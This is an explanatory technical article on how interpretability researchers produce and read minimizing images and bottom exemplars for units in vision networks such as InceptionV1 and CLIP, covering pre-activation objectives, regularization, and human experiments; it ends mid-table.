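# Minimizing Activations: What the Negative Side of a Vision Unit Shows

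## Vision units, their signed values and the images used to explain them

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and outputs information about the image, such as the name of the object in it. It computes that output using thousands of small detectors. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, usually explain a detector by collecting images that give it a high value. If those images show dog snouts, they label it a snout detector. Particular images also give the same detector its lowest value, which is often well below zero. To interpret those images, readers need some knowledge of how a detector's value is computed and how researchers produce or choose the images meant to explain it.

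### From weights to a signed value

The building block of a vision network is the unit. A unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight that training has set, adds up the products, and adds one more learned constant, the bias. The sum is the unit's pre-activation, z:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The network then passes z through an activation function, which in the networks discussed here is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU returns max(z, 0), so it leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero.

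Suppose a unit has three inputs with the values 2.0, 0.5 and 3.0, weights of 0.8, 0.4 and −1.0, and a bias of 0.1. Its pre-activation is 1.6 + 0.2 − 3.0 + 0.1 = −1.1, which ReLU turns into 0. If the third input drops to 1.0, the pre-activation rises to 0.9 and ReLU leaves it unchanged. If the third input rises to 10, the pre-activation falls to −8.1, and the next layer receives the same 0 as it did for −1.1.

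In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also interpret a positive weight as an earlier unit exciting a later one, and a negative weight as the earlier unit inhibiting it. Past the first layer, a unit's inputs have been through a ReLU, so none is negative. Its pre-activation can therefore fall below zero only because of negative weights or a negative bias.

In a convolutional network, each unit applies one set of weights at every position of the image. The resulting grid of values is called a channel. The word "unit" can refer to either a whole channel or the single neuron at one position, since the two share their weights. A channel has many values per image, so giving it a single activation requires choosing one position or taking the average or maximum.

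A unit in an early layer depends only on a small patch of the image, called its receptive field. *Zoom In* and similar work also treat combinations of units as detectors. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, written as a vector v with one entry per unit, and its activation is the dot product of v with the layer's values. A single unit is the special case in which v has a 1 for that unit and zeros elsewhere. Flipping every sign in v flips the sign of the activation, so the negative end of one direction is the positive end of the opposite one. After the ReLU, a single unit lacks this symmetry because its output can't go below zero.

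Any direction can be studied, but the activation function gives a reason to single out units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that ReLU acts on each unit separately. This distinguishes the unit axes from other directions and encourages meaningful features to line up with them during training, but doesn't guarantee it. The evidence fits this loosely. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do.

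### InceptionV1 and CLIP

Most of the evidence about negative ends comes from two networks. The older one is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built it to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. The network takes images 224 pixels wide and applies ReLU after every convolution. Interpretability papers call its first three convolutional layers conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, and the nine that follow mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. A "mixed" layer applies filters of several sizes, up to 5×5, in parallel and stacks their outputs. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, for example, each unit has inputs from a 5×5 window across 32 channels, so it has 800 weights, plus a bias.

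The receptive field grows quickly with depth. By the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a layer whose filter is k positions wide adds k − 1 times the product of all earlier strides. A stride is the step by which a filter moves. The first layer of InceptionV1 has a 7×7 filter, which covers 7 pixels. Two pooling steps (which shrink the grid by keeping the largest value in each neighbourhood) and a 3×3 convolution bring this to 27 pixels. The product of the strides is then 8, so a 5×5 filter in mixed3a adds 4 × 8 = 32 pixels and reaches 59. The table applies the same arithmetic to later layers and lists the kinds of content that appear in each layer, using the descriptions in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* for the mixed layers.

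| Layer | Channels | Grid of positions | Largest receptive field (pixels) | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 | edges, colour contrasts |
| mixed3a | 256 | 28 × 28 | 59 | simple textures |
| mixed3b | 480 | 28 × 28 | 91 | more complex textures, still local |
| mixed4a | 512 | 14 × 14 | 171 | dog eyes, bookshelves, other parts of objects |
| mixed4d | 528 | 14 × 14 | 363 | dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
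| mixed5b | 1,024 | 7 × 7 | 715 | collages that are hard to name |

The other network is the image half of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP without a list of categories, using 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. One half of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and the other does the same for a text. Each training step adjusts both halves on a batch of 32,768 pairs, so that the vectors of matching images and texts point in similar directions and those of all mismatched ones point in different directions.

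The image half exists in several versions. The relevant one here is RN50-x4, a residual network (ResNet, a standard convolutional design) that uses about four times the compute of the common ResNet-50. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied its single units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and found detectors far more abstract than those of InceptionV1. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him, and the written word "spider". The difference probably comes from the training task. A network that has to tell apart a hundred or so breeds of dog develops many units for fur and snouts, whereas captions on the internet often mention people, places, brands and moods.

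### Making an image for a unit

The main way to produce an explanatory image from scratch goes by the name of activation maximization. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give its standard form. Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on image x. The aim is the image that makes a(x) as large as possible, and the usual method is gradient ascent:

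x_new = x_old + ε · ∂a/∂x

The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay frozen and the pixels change. It starts from random noise. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the activation would rise if that pixel were slightly brighter. Each pixel then moves a small step ε in the direction that raises the activation, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The result is a maximizing image. Reversing the sign of the objective gives a minimizing image, though the ReLU introduces some complications.

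The target can be a single neuron at one position or an entire channel. The choice affects how the image looks. In early layers, where receptive fields are small, optimizing a whole channel fills the image with repeats of one small pattern.

Without added constraints, the method typically produces noise instead of a recognizable image. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimized for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, which is fine speckle that changes from one pixel to the next. There are vastly many possible images, and most of those that activate a unit look nothing like photographs. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the noise to strided convolutions and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but says the full cause is unclear.

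The remedy is regularization, a constraint or penalty that keeps the image closer to natural ones. In the simplest version the optimizer maximizes a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is large for images with some unwanted property. Three families are common:

- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image a little at each step. They remove noise, and with it some genuine sharp edges.
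- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can generate. These give the most lifelike results, at the price of some doubt about which of the two networks a given detail came from.

The optimizer can also adjust the strengths of waves of different fineness (the Fourier basis) instead of raw pixels. The waves are scaled so that fine detail is not favoured, and the colour channels are decorrelated. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps of this kind, combined with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5 per cent.

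A maximizing image shows what excites a unit among the images that the regularizer favours, so a different regularizer can give a different picture of the same unit. Minimizing images depend on the regularizer in the same way.

### Searching a dataset instead

The alternative is to run a large set of real images through the network and keep those with the most extreme activations. These images are called exemplars. Top exemplars have the highest activations, and bottom exemplars have the lowest. A researcher can also sample exemplars from the middle of the range.

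Dataset exemplars are ambiguous. If a unit's top exemplars all show a bird on a branch, either the bird or the branch could be responsible, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. The dataset may also lack an image that would distinguish the two, and the few top images that researchers usually inspect may show only one of several things the unit responds to. Optimized images are less ambiguous because whatever appears in them raised the activation, or at least satisfied the regularizer.

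The two methods work best as a check on each other. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 143 in mixed4a. A single maximizing image contains eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. When the optimizer has to produce several different images, some have no eyes and one has upward curves, but all have fur texture. The exemplars are also mostly furry, apart from a spoon whose colour and texture happen to resemble dog fur. Anyone who saw only the first image would have named the unit wrongly. A single minimizing image carries the same risk, and researchers usually have less idea what to expect from it.

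### Units with more than one meaning

A polysemantic unit has no single name because it responds to several unrelated concepts. The stock example is unit 55 in mixed4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic with recognizable parts, and 6 per cent uninterpretable.

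The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, so the presence of one feature slightly raises or lowers the readings of others. A network can tolerate this as long as most features are absent from most images. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic units do not prove superposition, since features that don't overlap also produce them if their directions are rotated away from the unit axes. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives independent evidence that the units in InceptionV1 do not individually represent all of its features. It reports using sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into a larger set of directions, to find curve detectors that no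 single unit represents.

Superposition also affects what low values can mean. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data, rarely present features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along one axis. A high value on that axis indicates one feature and a low value indicates the other, even though the two are unrelated. Those networks do not apply a ReLU to the shared axis, so the next layer receives the negative value. In InceptionV1 and CLIP, by contrast, a ReLU sets a unit's negative pre-activation to zero before the next layer receives it.

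Goh and colleagues report that negative pre-activations in CLIP are often interpretable, although one might expect a unit's lowest values to have no pattern. What do the images at a unit's negative end have in common? Did training produce that pattern because it is useful, or is it a by-product of weights that serve the positive end?

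## How an image is optimized to lower a unit

A minimizing image comes out of the same loop as a maximizing one, with one sign changed. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, write the objective as

x* = argmin z(x)

Here z(x) is the unit's pre-activation on image x, and argmin means the image at which z is lowest. Since z is lowest where −z is highest, code that maximizes a unit can also minimize it when given −z as the target. Minimizing along a direction v is the same as maximizing along −v.

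The noise start, the random shifts and rotations and the number of steps can all stay as they are. Only the update changes, so that every pixel moves against the gradient instead of along it:

x_new = x_old − ε · ∂z/∂x

### Why the target is the pre-activation

If the target were the unit's output, ReLU(z), the gradient would, by the chain rule, be ∂z/∂x multiplied by the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If the noise image gives z = 0.9 and each step lowers z by 0.2, the fifth step takes z to −0.1. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and the image stops changing. If the noise image gives z = −0.1, the image never changes. Both final images minimize ReLU(z), because it is 0 for every negative z, but they show only that the unit is off.

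Optimizing z directly removes this problem for that unit. The ReLUs in earlier layers stay because the network uses them to compute z.

Lucid, an open-source TensorFlow library that implements the methods of *Feature Visualization*, makes the choice explicit in its layer names. Adding `_pre_relu` to the name of a layer selects the values before the activation function. Its tutorial maximizes unit 476 of mixed4a with the objective `objectives.channel("mixed4a_pre_relu", 476)`. The minimizing version is

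`-objectives.channel("mixed4a_pre_relu", 476)`

and the rest of the code stays the same. Lucent, the PyTorch counterpart, follows the opposite convention internally: its channel objective is the negative of the mean activation, and the optimizer makes that as small as possible. A minus sign in front still produces a minimizing image, because it cancels the one already there.

### The linear case

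For a unit in the first layer, the minimizing image is easy to work out by hand. The unit's pre-activation is a linear function of the pixels, z = w·x + b, where x lists the pixel values in its receptive field, measured as differences from mid-grey. Without a limit on x, z would have no lowest value, because doubling an image's contrast doubles w·x. Erhan's original version of activation maximization fixes the norm of x (its length as a vector) at some value ρ, as Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* explains.

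The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, in either direction:

−ρ‖w‖ ≤ w·x ≤ ρ‖w‖

The upper limit is reached only when x points the same way as w, and the lower limit only when x points the opposite way. The maximizer is therefore ρw/‖w‖ and the minimizer is −ρw/‖w‖.

Suppose w = (3, −4) and ρ = 1. The length of w is 5, so the maximizer is (0.6, −0.8), which gives 1.8 + 3.2 + b = 5 + b. The minimizer is (−0.6, 0.8), which gives −5 + b. Both values are 5 away from b, so they are equally far from zero only if b = 0.

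The minimizer is the photographic negative of the maximizer, with light and dark swapped and every colour replaced by its complement, as in the reversed colours of conv2d0. The same holds if the limit applies to each pixel separately. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and the same weights, the maximizer is (1, 0) and the minimizer is (0, 1), but the unit's values are now 3 + b and −4 + b, which are no longer symmetric around b.

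In this case the minimizing image contains no information that the maximizing image lacks, but it may still matter to the network. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* notes that Gabor filters, first-layer units that respond to edges or stripes of one orientation, almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. A single filter detects an edge only at some offsets, and its partner detects it at offsets the first one misses. Apart from any difference in bias, one filter's minimizing image is its partner's maximizing image, so the partner passes on to the next layer what the first filter's ReLU discards.

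### Why the reversal fails one layer later

Now put a ReLU between the input and the unit. Let the second-layer unit have a weight of 1 on one first-layer unit and −1 on another, where each of those two simply reads one input:

z = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

If z = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) and the norm of (x₁, x₂) is fixed at 1, the maximum of z is 1, at (1, 0), because the first ReLU can't exceed 1 and the second can't fall below 0. By the same reasoning, the minimum is −1, at (0, 1). Reversing the maximizer gives (−1, 0), where both ReLUs return zero and z is 0, because the reversed image turns off the feature that excites the unit without turning on the one that inhibits it.

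| Input | ReLU(x₁) | ReLU(x₂) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the maximizer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0), the maximizer reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), the minimizer | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The two ends now depend on two separate features. The arithmetic doesn't require these features to be opposites or even related, so one could be fur and the other printed text.

Hesse and colleagues built a small network with this structure by hand, based on a classic model of how flies detect motion. It takes two consecutive video frames as input. Its first layer has one feature for left-to-right motion and one for right-to-left motion, each followed by a ReLU, and its first output is the left-to-right feature minus the right-to-left feature. The patch that drives this output lowest shows right-to-left motion. This is what a person would call the opposite of left-to-right motion, and it appears because the researchers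 chose to subtract that feature. Reversing the pixel values of a left-to-right patch wouldn't have produced it, because a bright dot moving right would become a dark dot still moving right.

The network's second output averages the two motion features. Its least activating patch gives a value of 0, because no input can push it lower. So this kind of unit is low only when excitation is missing, whereas particular image content can lower the other kind.

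### Choices that change the picture

Most units are many layers deep, and there the minimizer has no formula. The picture depends on how the researcher sets up the search.

The objective can target a single position or the whole channel. A single-position objective takes z at one place in the grid, usually the centre, so only pixels in that neuron's receptive field change. A channel objective takes the mean of z over all positions (196 in mixed4a). A pattern that drives one position to −20 and leaves the rest at 0 has a mean of about −0.1, while a pattern that gives −2 everywhere has a mean of −2. The channel objective therefore favours textures that repeat well across the image, rather than objects that appear once. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* reports that from around mixed4c, where units respond to things like dogs on leashes, the single-position objective often gives the clearer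 picture.

The limit on norm or contrast affects any comparison between a unit's minimum and maximum activations. If the minimizing image has more contrast than the maximizing one, it may push the activation further from zero for that reason alone, so some studies of visual-cortex models give the two images equal contrast.

Regularization strongly affects the values reached as well as the look of the image. In the Lucid tutorial, maximizing unit 476 of mixed4a for 512 steps brings the objective to about 2,420 without random transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with larger shifts, rotations and rescaling. For unit 2 of the same layer, also after 512 steps, optimizing raw pixels reaches 809, compared with 1,191 for the Fourier basis with decorrelated colours. These are single maximizing runs, but nothing about them is specific to the positive end, so a reported minimum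 such as −900 means little without the settings that produced it.

The random start matters because of the earlier ReLUs. In the two-ReLU example, suppose the search starts at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.8. The second ReLU is off and passes no gradient, so nothing pushes x₂ above zero, even though that would lower z. The optimizer lowers x₁ until the first ReLU is off too, and stops at z = 0. A search that starts with a positive x₂ reaches z = −1. Half of the starting points on the circle lead to the wrong answer. A real network has far more paths from the pixels to the unit, so a search is less likely to get stuck this completely, but different starts can still produce different images.

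The obvious remedy is to run the search several times. Keeping only the lowest result gives the best estimate of the minimum but discards other patterns that may suppress the unit nearly as well. *Feature Visualization* describes an alternative method of optimizing a batch of images together, with a penalty for resembling one another. To measure resemblance, the method builds a table for each image of how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions, then compares the tables. The penalty can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes.

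### Directions, and objectives that multiply by the cosine

For a direction, the plain dot product has a weakness. Write h for the layer's values at one position. The product h·v grows when h turns towards v, but also when h simply gets longer, so an image that excites much of the layer can score well while h points mostly elsewhere. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which maps the combinations of units that InceptionV1 uses, therefore multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v:

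(h·v) × cosⁿ = (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

The article reports that this helps in practice. For minimizing, it holds a trap. At the negative end the dot product and the cosine are both negative, and if n is odd the signs cancel. Suppose an image gives h·v = −8 and a cosine of −0.8:

| Objective | Value for v | Value for −v |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product alone (n = 0) | −8 | 8 |
| n = 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| n = 2 | −5.12 | 5.12 |
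| n = 4, cosine replaced by 0.1 if lower | −0.0008 | 3.28 |

With n = 1, the objective is identical for v and −v, so the optimization may produce the opposite end from the one requested, depending on the random start. An even power avoids this because it keeps the sign.

The last row follows the code in *Simple Activation Atlas*, a Lucid notebook that reproduces the article's results. Its cosine term can't fall below 0.1, so the objective always has the same sign as the dot product, whatever power the cosine term is raised to. Minimizing with this version means passing −v to the objective. Putting a minus sign in front of the objective would also lower h·v, but the cosine term would stay at 0.1 and the angle would no longer affect the objective.

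The lowest possible value of v · h also depends on whether h is taken before or after the layer's ReLU. Suppose v = (0.6, −0.8) and h has length 1. Before the ReLU, the lowest value is −1, at h = (−0.6, 0.8). After it, neither entry of h can be negative, so the lowest value is −0.8, at h = (0, 1). The search still has a gradient to follow after the ReLU, because it can raise the second unit, which has a negative entry in v, but how far the first unit falls below zero no longer affects the result.

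### Other activation functions

Many newer networks use activation functions other than ReLU. Vision Transformers, for instance, usually use GELU, a smooth function that resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. Swish has a similar shape. The table shows each function's output for two negative pre-activations.

| Function | Output at z = −1 | Output at z = −5 | Lowest output |
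|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0, for every z ≤ 0 |
| GELU | −0.16 | about 0 | −0.17, near z = −0.75 |
| Swish | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.28, near z = −1.28 |
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.01) | −0.01 | −0.05 | none |
| tanh | −0.76 | −0.9999 | approaches −1 |

Minimizing the output also fails with GELU or Swish, but less obviously than with ReLU. The gradient doesn't vanish at zero, so the image keeps changing and the optimization seems to be working, but z settles at the activation function's minimum. For GELU, the minimum is near z = −0.75, so an optimizer starting from z = −5 would move z back up. The resulting image would suppress the unit only mildly. The remedy is again to minimize z instead of the output.

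Leaky ReLU and tanh always increase with their input, so in principle the same image minimizes both the output and the pre-activation z. With tanh, the gradient becomes tiny far below zero, so z is still easier to minimize. Both functions pass negative values on to the next layer, and Hesse and colleagues point out that a unit might encode a feature's presence by negative values and its absence by positive ones, in which case a reader would have to swap the meanings of the maximizing and minimizing images. They leave the search for real cases to future work.

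### Searching for the least activating patches

A unit's bottom exemplars can also be small patches cut from larger images. For ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues slide a 48 × 48 pixel window over the validation images in steps of 16 pixels, which yields 144 patches from a 224-pixel image. For each unit, they keep the eight patches with the lowest activations. The patches contain real fur, faces and objects, which are easier to recognize than synthesized patterns. For their illustrations, the researchers picked three of the eight by hand so that each set showed a single concept, and they acknowledge that this makes the units look tidier than they are.

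A search can only find images that are in the dataset. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, measured the effect of this limit using network models of neurons in V4, an area of the macaque visual cortex. For one model neuron, they searched ever larger sets of photographs, up to 30 million. To make the most extreme response at either end more extreme by a fixed amount, they had to multiply the number of images. The images found at each end resembled those from the full set only once the search covered about a million images. A guided search needs to evaluate far fewer. Their tool ImageBeagle moves from each image to whichever similar image gives the better response, and it often came close to the best of the 30 million after evaluating about 10,000.

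Synthesis reached more extreme values than the search did, but the synthesized images looked much alike. When Gondur and colleagues showed both kinds of image to the monkeys, natural images suppressed the real neurons more strongly than synthesized ones did, although both kinds excited them about equally well. This counts against synthesis when the network is a stand-in for something else. When the network itself is the object of study, the low value of a synthesized image is a fact about the unit, though it may not apply to photographs. The least activating patches are a first check on whether it does. If they share a texture or a shape with the minimizing image, the pattern is probably not a product of the regularizer.

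### What a nearly blank image would mean

A minimizing image could also come out almost uniformly grey. This suggests that nothing suppresses the unit, as with the averaging output of the motion detector. If all of a unit's weights on the previous layer are zero or positive, and that layer ends in a ReLU, then z cannot fall below the bias b. Any image that leaves the unit's inputs at zero gives z = b, and a blank image may well do so.

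A grey picture alone doesn't show that nothing suppresses the unit, because it can have other causes. The search may have failed. If it has no gradient, for instance because it targets the output of the ReLU, a run that starts from faint noise ends with faint noise, which looks grey. A strong penalty on contrast may also have erased a pattern that does suppress the unit. Or the grey itself may suppress the unit, if the unit has negative weights on detectors of smooth, empty surfaces.

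The values help tell these cases apart. If z on a plain grey image is close to b, and optimizing from several starts with weaker regularization gets no lower, the unit probably has no inhibiting features. If z on grey is far below b, the blankness itself suppresses the unit. If the least activating dataset patches give values well below that of the optimized image, the optimizer has not found the minimum. Gondur and colleagues expected mostly featureless, low-contrast images at the negative end in the V4 models, but some were as vivid as those at the positive end.

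## What the two ends of InceptionV1 units look like

Researchers have published pictures of both ends for only a few of InceptionV1's units, partly because the network has so many. Its nine mixed layers contain more than 5,000 channels, according to Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features*. Showing one optimized image and four exemplars for each end of every channel would take over 50,000 pictures. Most of the evidence therefore consists of examples, and its strength depends on how researchers chose them.

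The least cherry-picked examples come from *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin et al., 2024), which shows the top and bottom exemplars of randomly chosen units side by side. It does the same for k-means directions. K-means groups similar activation vectors from a layer, and the centre of each group serves as the vector v. The two ends of a unit or direction are clearly related in the first layer, but in mixed5a, near the end of the network, it is hard to see any relation.

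### Reversed colours in the first layer

In conv2d0, the bottom exemplars look roughly like the top ones with their colours reversed. For example, a unit that is highest on patches with orange above blue would be lowest on patches with blue above orange. This is expected from the linear case, since no ReLU comes before this layer.

Real photographs can show the reversal because a conv2d0 receptive field is only 7 pixels wide. A patch that small has room for little more than an edge or a change of colour, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images probably contain nearly every such patch and its reverse. It is fair to call the two ends opposites, though they match only roughly because the search is limited to existing patches.

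The early colour units contrast a colour with its near-complement, such as blue with yellow. A few layers later, from mixed3a on, many colour units contrast a colour with the absence of colour, so their two ends are opposites in saturation. One group of units in mixed3a detects black-and-white patches, and almost all of their large weights are negative weights on colour detectors, so any strong colour should drive them down. Reversing the colours of a grey patch would not show this negative end, because it only gives another grey patch.

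### Curves in mixed3b

The best-documented negative end is that of unit 379 in mixed3b. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that this unit responds to curves of one orientation, largely regardless of their colour, brightness or texture. Its most negative values come from patches with curves turned more than 45 degrees away from that orientation. Straight lines and patches without any arc tend to give values near zero.

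This unit's average pre-activation across the dataset is about −200, and it fires in only 11 per cent of cases, so a value slightly below zero means little. The negative end consists of values far below that average.

Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations, because someone who can see the activations can convince themselves of a pattern that isn't there. He had sampled the same number of images from each activation band 100 wide, so rare extreme values were as well represented as common ones. The four labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", and they separated cleanly into different ranges of activation. These were one person's judgements of one unit. Labelling took so much work that the researchers studied only one of the ten curve detectors in the layer, but they expect the main findings to apply to the other nine.

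The label "opposing curve" applies to any curve oriented more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation in either direction, a range that spans 270 of the 360 degrees. It therefore includes curves at right angles to the preferred one, not just those turned upside down.

In conv2d2 and mixed3a, curve detectors respond most to one range of orientations, but they also respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees away. Cammarata and colleagues call these weak responses echoes, and found none in mixed3b. Because of these echoes, the upside-down curve is not the input that gives a mixed3a curve detector its lowest activation.

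Photographs also leave some doubt about which property of a patch matters. Many of the top exemplars for unit 379 are clocks, so the unit could be a clock detector. The researchers therefore drew artificial curves and varied only their orientation and curvature. The best drawings raised the unit's value up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and their orientation and curvature were close to those in the maximizing image. Since the drawings contain no clocks or other objects, this is good evidence that the unit's value depends on the curve's shape and orientation.

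In a second example from the same layer, Hamblin and colleagues report that low spatial frequencies, meaning broad and gradual changes in brightness, drive down unit 9's activation. Frequency is also a scale that researchers can control, so they could blur a photograph by degrees and check whether the activation falls steadily. If it falls only when the image contains a particular smooth object, frequency would be the wrong description.

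### Wheels and eyes in mixed4d

In the middle layers, the positive end is often harder to interpret, which makes its opposite harder to name. *Feature Visualization* shows both ends of unit 492 in mixed4a, but elsewhere it uses the same unit as an example of ambiguity, because the top exemplars could mean that the unit detects either buildings or sky. The opposite of "building" would presumably be some natural scene, while the opposite of "sky" might be a cluttered interior. A reader who doesn't know which of the two the unit detects can interpret the bottom exemplars either way.

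Textbook readers are most likely to know the example of unit 484 in mixed4d. Molnar shows its maximizing image, which is full of wheels, next to its minimizing image, which contains something that seems to have eyes. Both images come from optimizing the pre-activation, and the code is in a Lucid notebook about negative neurons. Molnar also states as a general rule that positive and negative activations "are unrelated".

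This is wrong as a general rule, since it fails for conv2d0 and for unit 379. It may hold for unit 484, but one picture of each end can't establish that. Stray eyes are a known artifact when the optimizer has to produce several different images, so it is worth checking whether eyes also appear in the unit's bottom exemplars. If they do, the two ends may be related, since wheels and eyes are both round and often have a dark centre inside a lighter ring. A wheel detector that mistook eyes for wheels would make many mistakes on a dataset full of animals, and strong suppression by eyes would prevent them. This explanation is speculative, but it shows how two ends that look unrelated to a person can still be connected in a way that is useful to the network.

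### Arbitrary pairs in mixed5a

By mixed5a, the pairs in the comparison by Hamblin and colleagues look arbitrary. This is partly to be expected, given what units in this layer detect. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* lists candles, balls, brass instruments and traffic lights among the examples. Such objects don't have opposites the way colours and orientations do, so whatever appears at the negative end of a brass instrument detector will seem an odd match.

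Units that respond to several things make the problem worse. The appendix shows such units from mixed4d onwards. One in mixed4e responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments such as guitars, and no single image could be the opposite of both.

An arbitrary pair can still consist of two meaningful images. The negative end of a random direction v should be as interpretable as the positive end, because v and −v are equally likely draws if each entry of v is as likely to be negative as positive. The finding that random directions often seem interpretable therefore covers their negative ends too. *Feature Visualization* shows directions from mixed3a, mixed4c, mixed4d and mixed5a, but these were hand-picked for interpretability, so they don't show how often random directions are interpretable. The argument also doesn't carry over to single units, because training may have shaped their positive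 and negative ends differently.

### Asking people to guess the bottom image

Whether a pair "looks arbitrary" is a matter of opinion, so Hamblin and colleagues tested it on 48 people. They took 15 k-means directions from each of three layers, conv2d0, mixed4a and mixed5a. In each trial, the participant saw six top exemplars of one direction, with nine more images below them. The participant had to pick out a new top exemplar and the bottom exemplar from among seven distractors, and was then told whether the choices were right. The chance of picking each one correctly by guessing was one in nine.

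People were good at finding the new top exemplar in all three layers, so they had evidently understood what the top exemplars had in common. They found the bottom exemplar significantly more often in conv2d0 than in mixed4a and mixed5a (p ≈ 0.00001), so that understanding helped them less with the bottom exemplar in the later layers.

The feedback may have contributed to the difference. In conv2d0, looking for the same pattern with its colours swapped works for every direction, so a participant could learn this rule in the first few trials and apply it to the rest. If the later layers had a similar rule, such as "choose the most similar object that is clearly something else", participants had the same chance to learn it. Their worse results suggest that no rule this simple works there, or at least none that people pick up in a short session.

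The main weakness is that each direction had only one bottom exemplar, so the result for a layer rests on 15 images, however many people took part. One odd photograph at the bottom of the ranking would strongly affect that result. In a related experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided this by building several trials for each unit, with different images in each. To build t trials, they took the 9t most activating images, sorted them into nine groups by activation, and drew one image from each group for every trial. The next t images in the ranking were the new ones to recognize. They chose the images at the negative end in the same way. With 20 trials, this uses 200 images from each end of a unit.

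Hamblin and colleagues did not test mixed3b, which lies between conv2d0 and mixed4a and contains the curve detectors. Participants might well have learned to pick the curve that points the opposite way from the one the unit detects. The results show that guessing gets harder somewhere after the first layer, but not where, or whether it gets harder for all kinds of units at once.

### Unpredictable images can still have content

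This experiment measured whether people who have seen a direction's top exemplars can pick out a bottom one. It doesn't show that bottom exemplars in later layers are a random assortment. Suppose printed text suppresses a direction whose top exemplars all show fur. People who have seen only fur would have no reason to choose the page of text from the nine images, though they could easily recognize it after seeing several of the direction's other bottom exemplars. Testing whether the images at the negative end have something in common requires showing people several of them.

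Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, as a control for a different purpose. In the standard version of the task, which Zimmermann and colleagues had used on a large scale, participants see a unit's top and bottom exemplars and decide which of two new images also activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues suspected that people could pass without understanding the positive end, by rejecting the image that resembled the bottom exemplars. They therefore replaced the top exemplars with images from the middle of the ranking (position 25,000 out of 50,000) and kept the bottom exemplars.

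| Network | Participants | Trials | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

For both networks, participants did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The middle-ranked images could give them very little information, so the bottom exemplars probably helped. This suggests that, for at least some units, the bottom exemplars share something that people can recognize in a new image.

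The effect is small, though. If people either know the answer or guess at random, 60.0 per cent correct means they knew it in about 20 per cent of trials, and 53.6 per cent means about 7 per cent. With the real top exemplars, participants had scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. People can recognize content at the negative end, but either much less of it than at the positive end or in far fewer units.

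### When "opposite" is the right word

We can call the two ends of a unit opposites, rather than just different, if three conditions hold. First, both ends lie on one visual dimension, such as colour, orientation or frequency, so that moving an image along it takes the unit from one end towards the other. Second, several images at each end lie at similar points on that dimension. Third, the relation predicts cases that nobody used to formulate it.

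| Case | Shared dimension | Agreement across images | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
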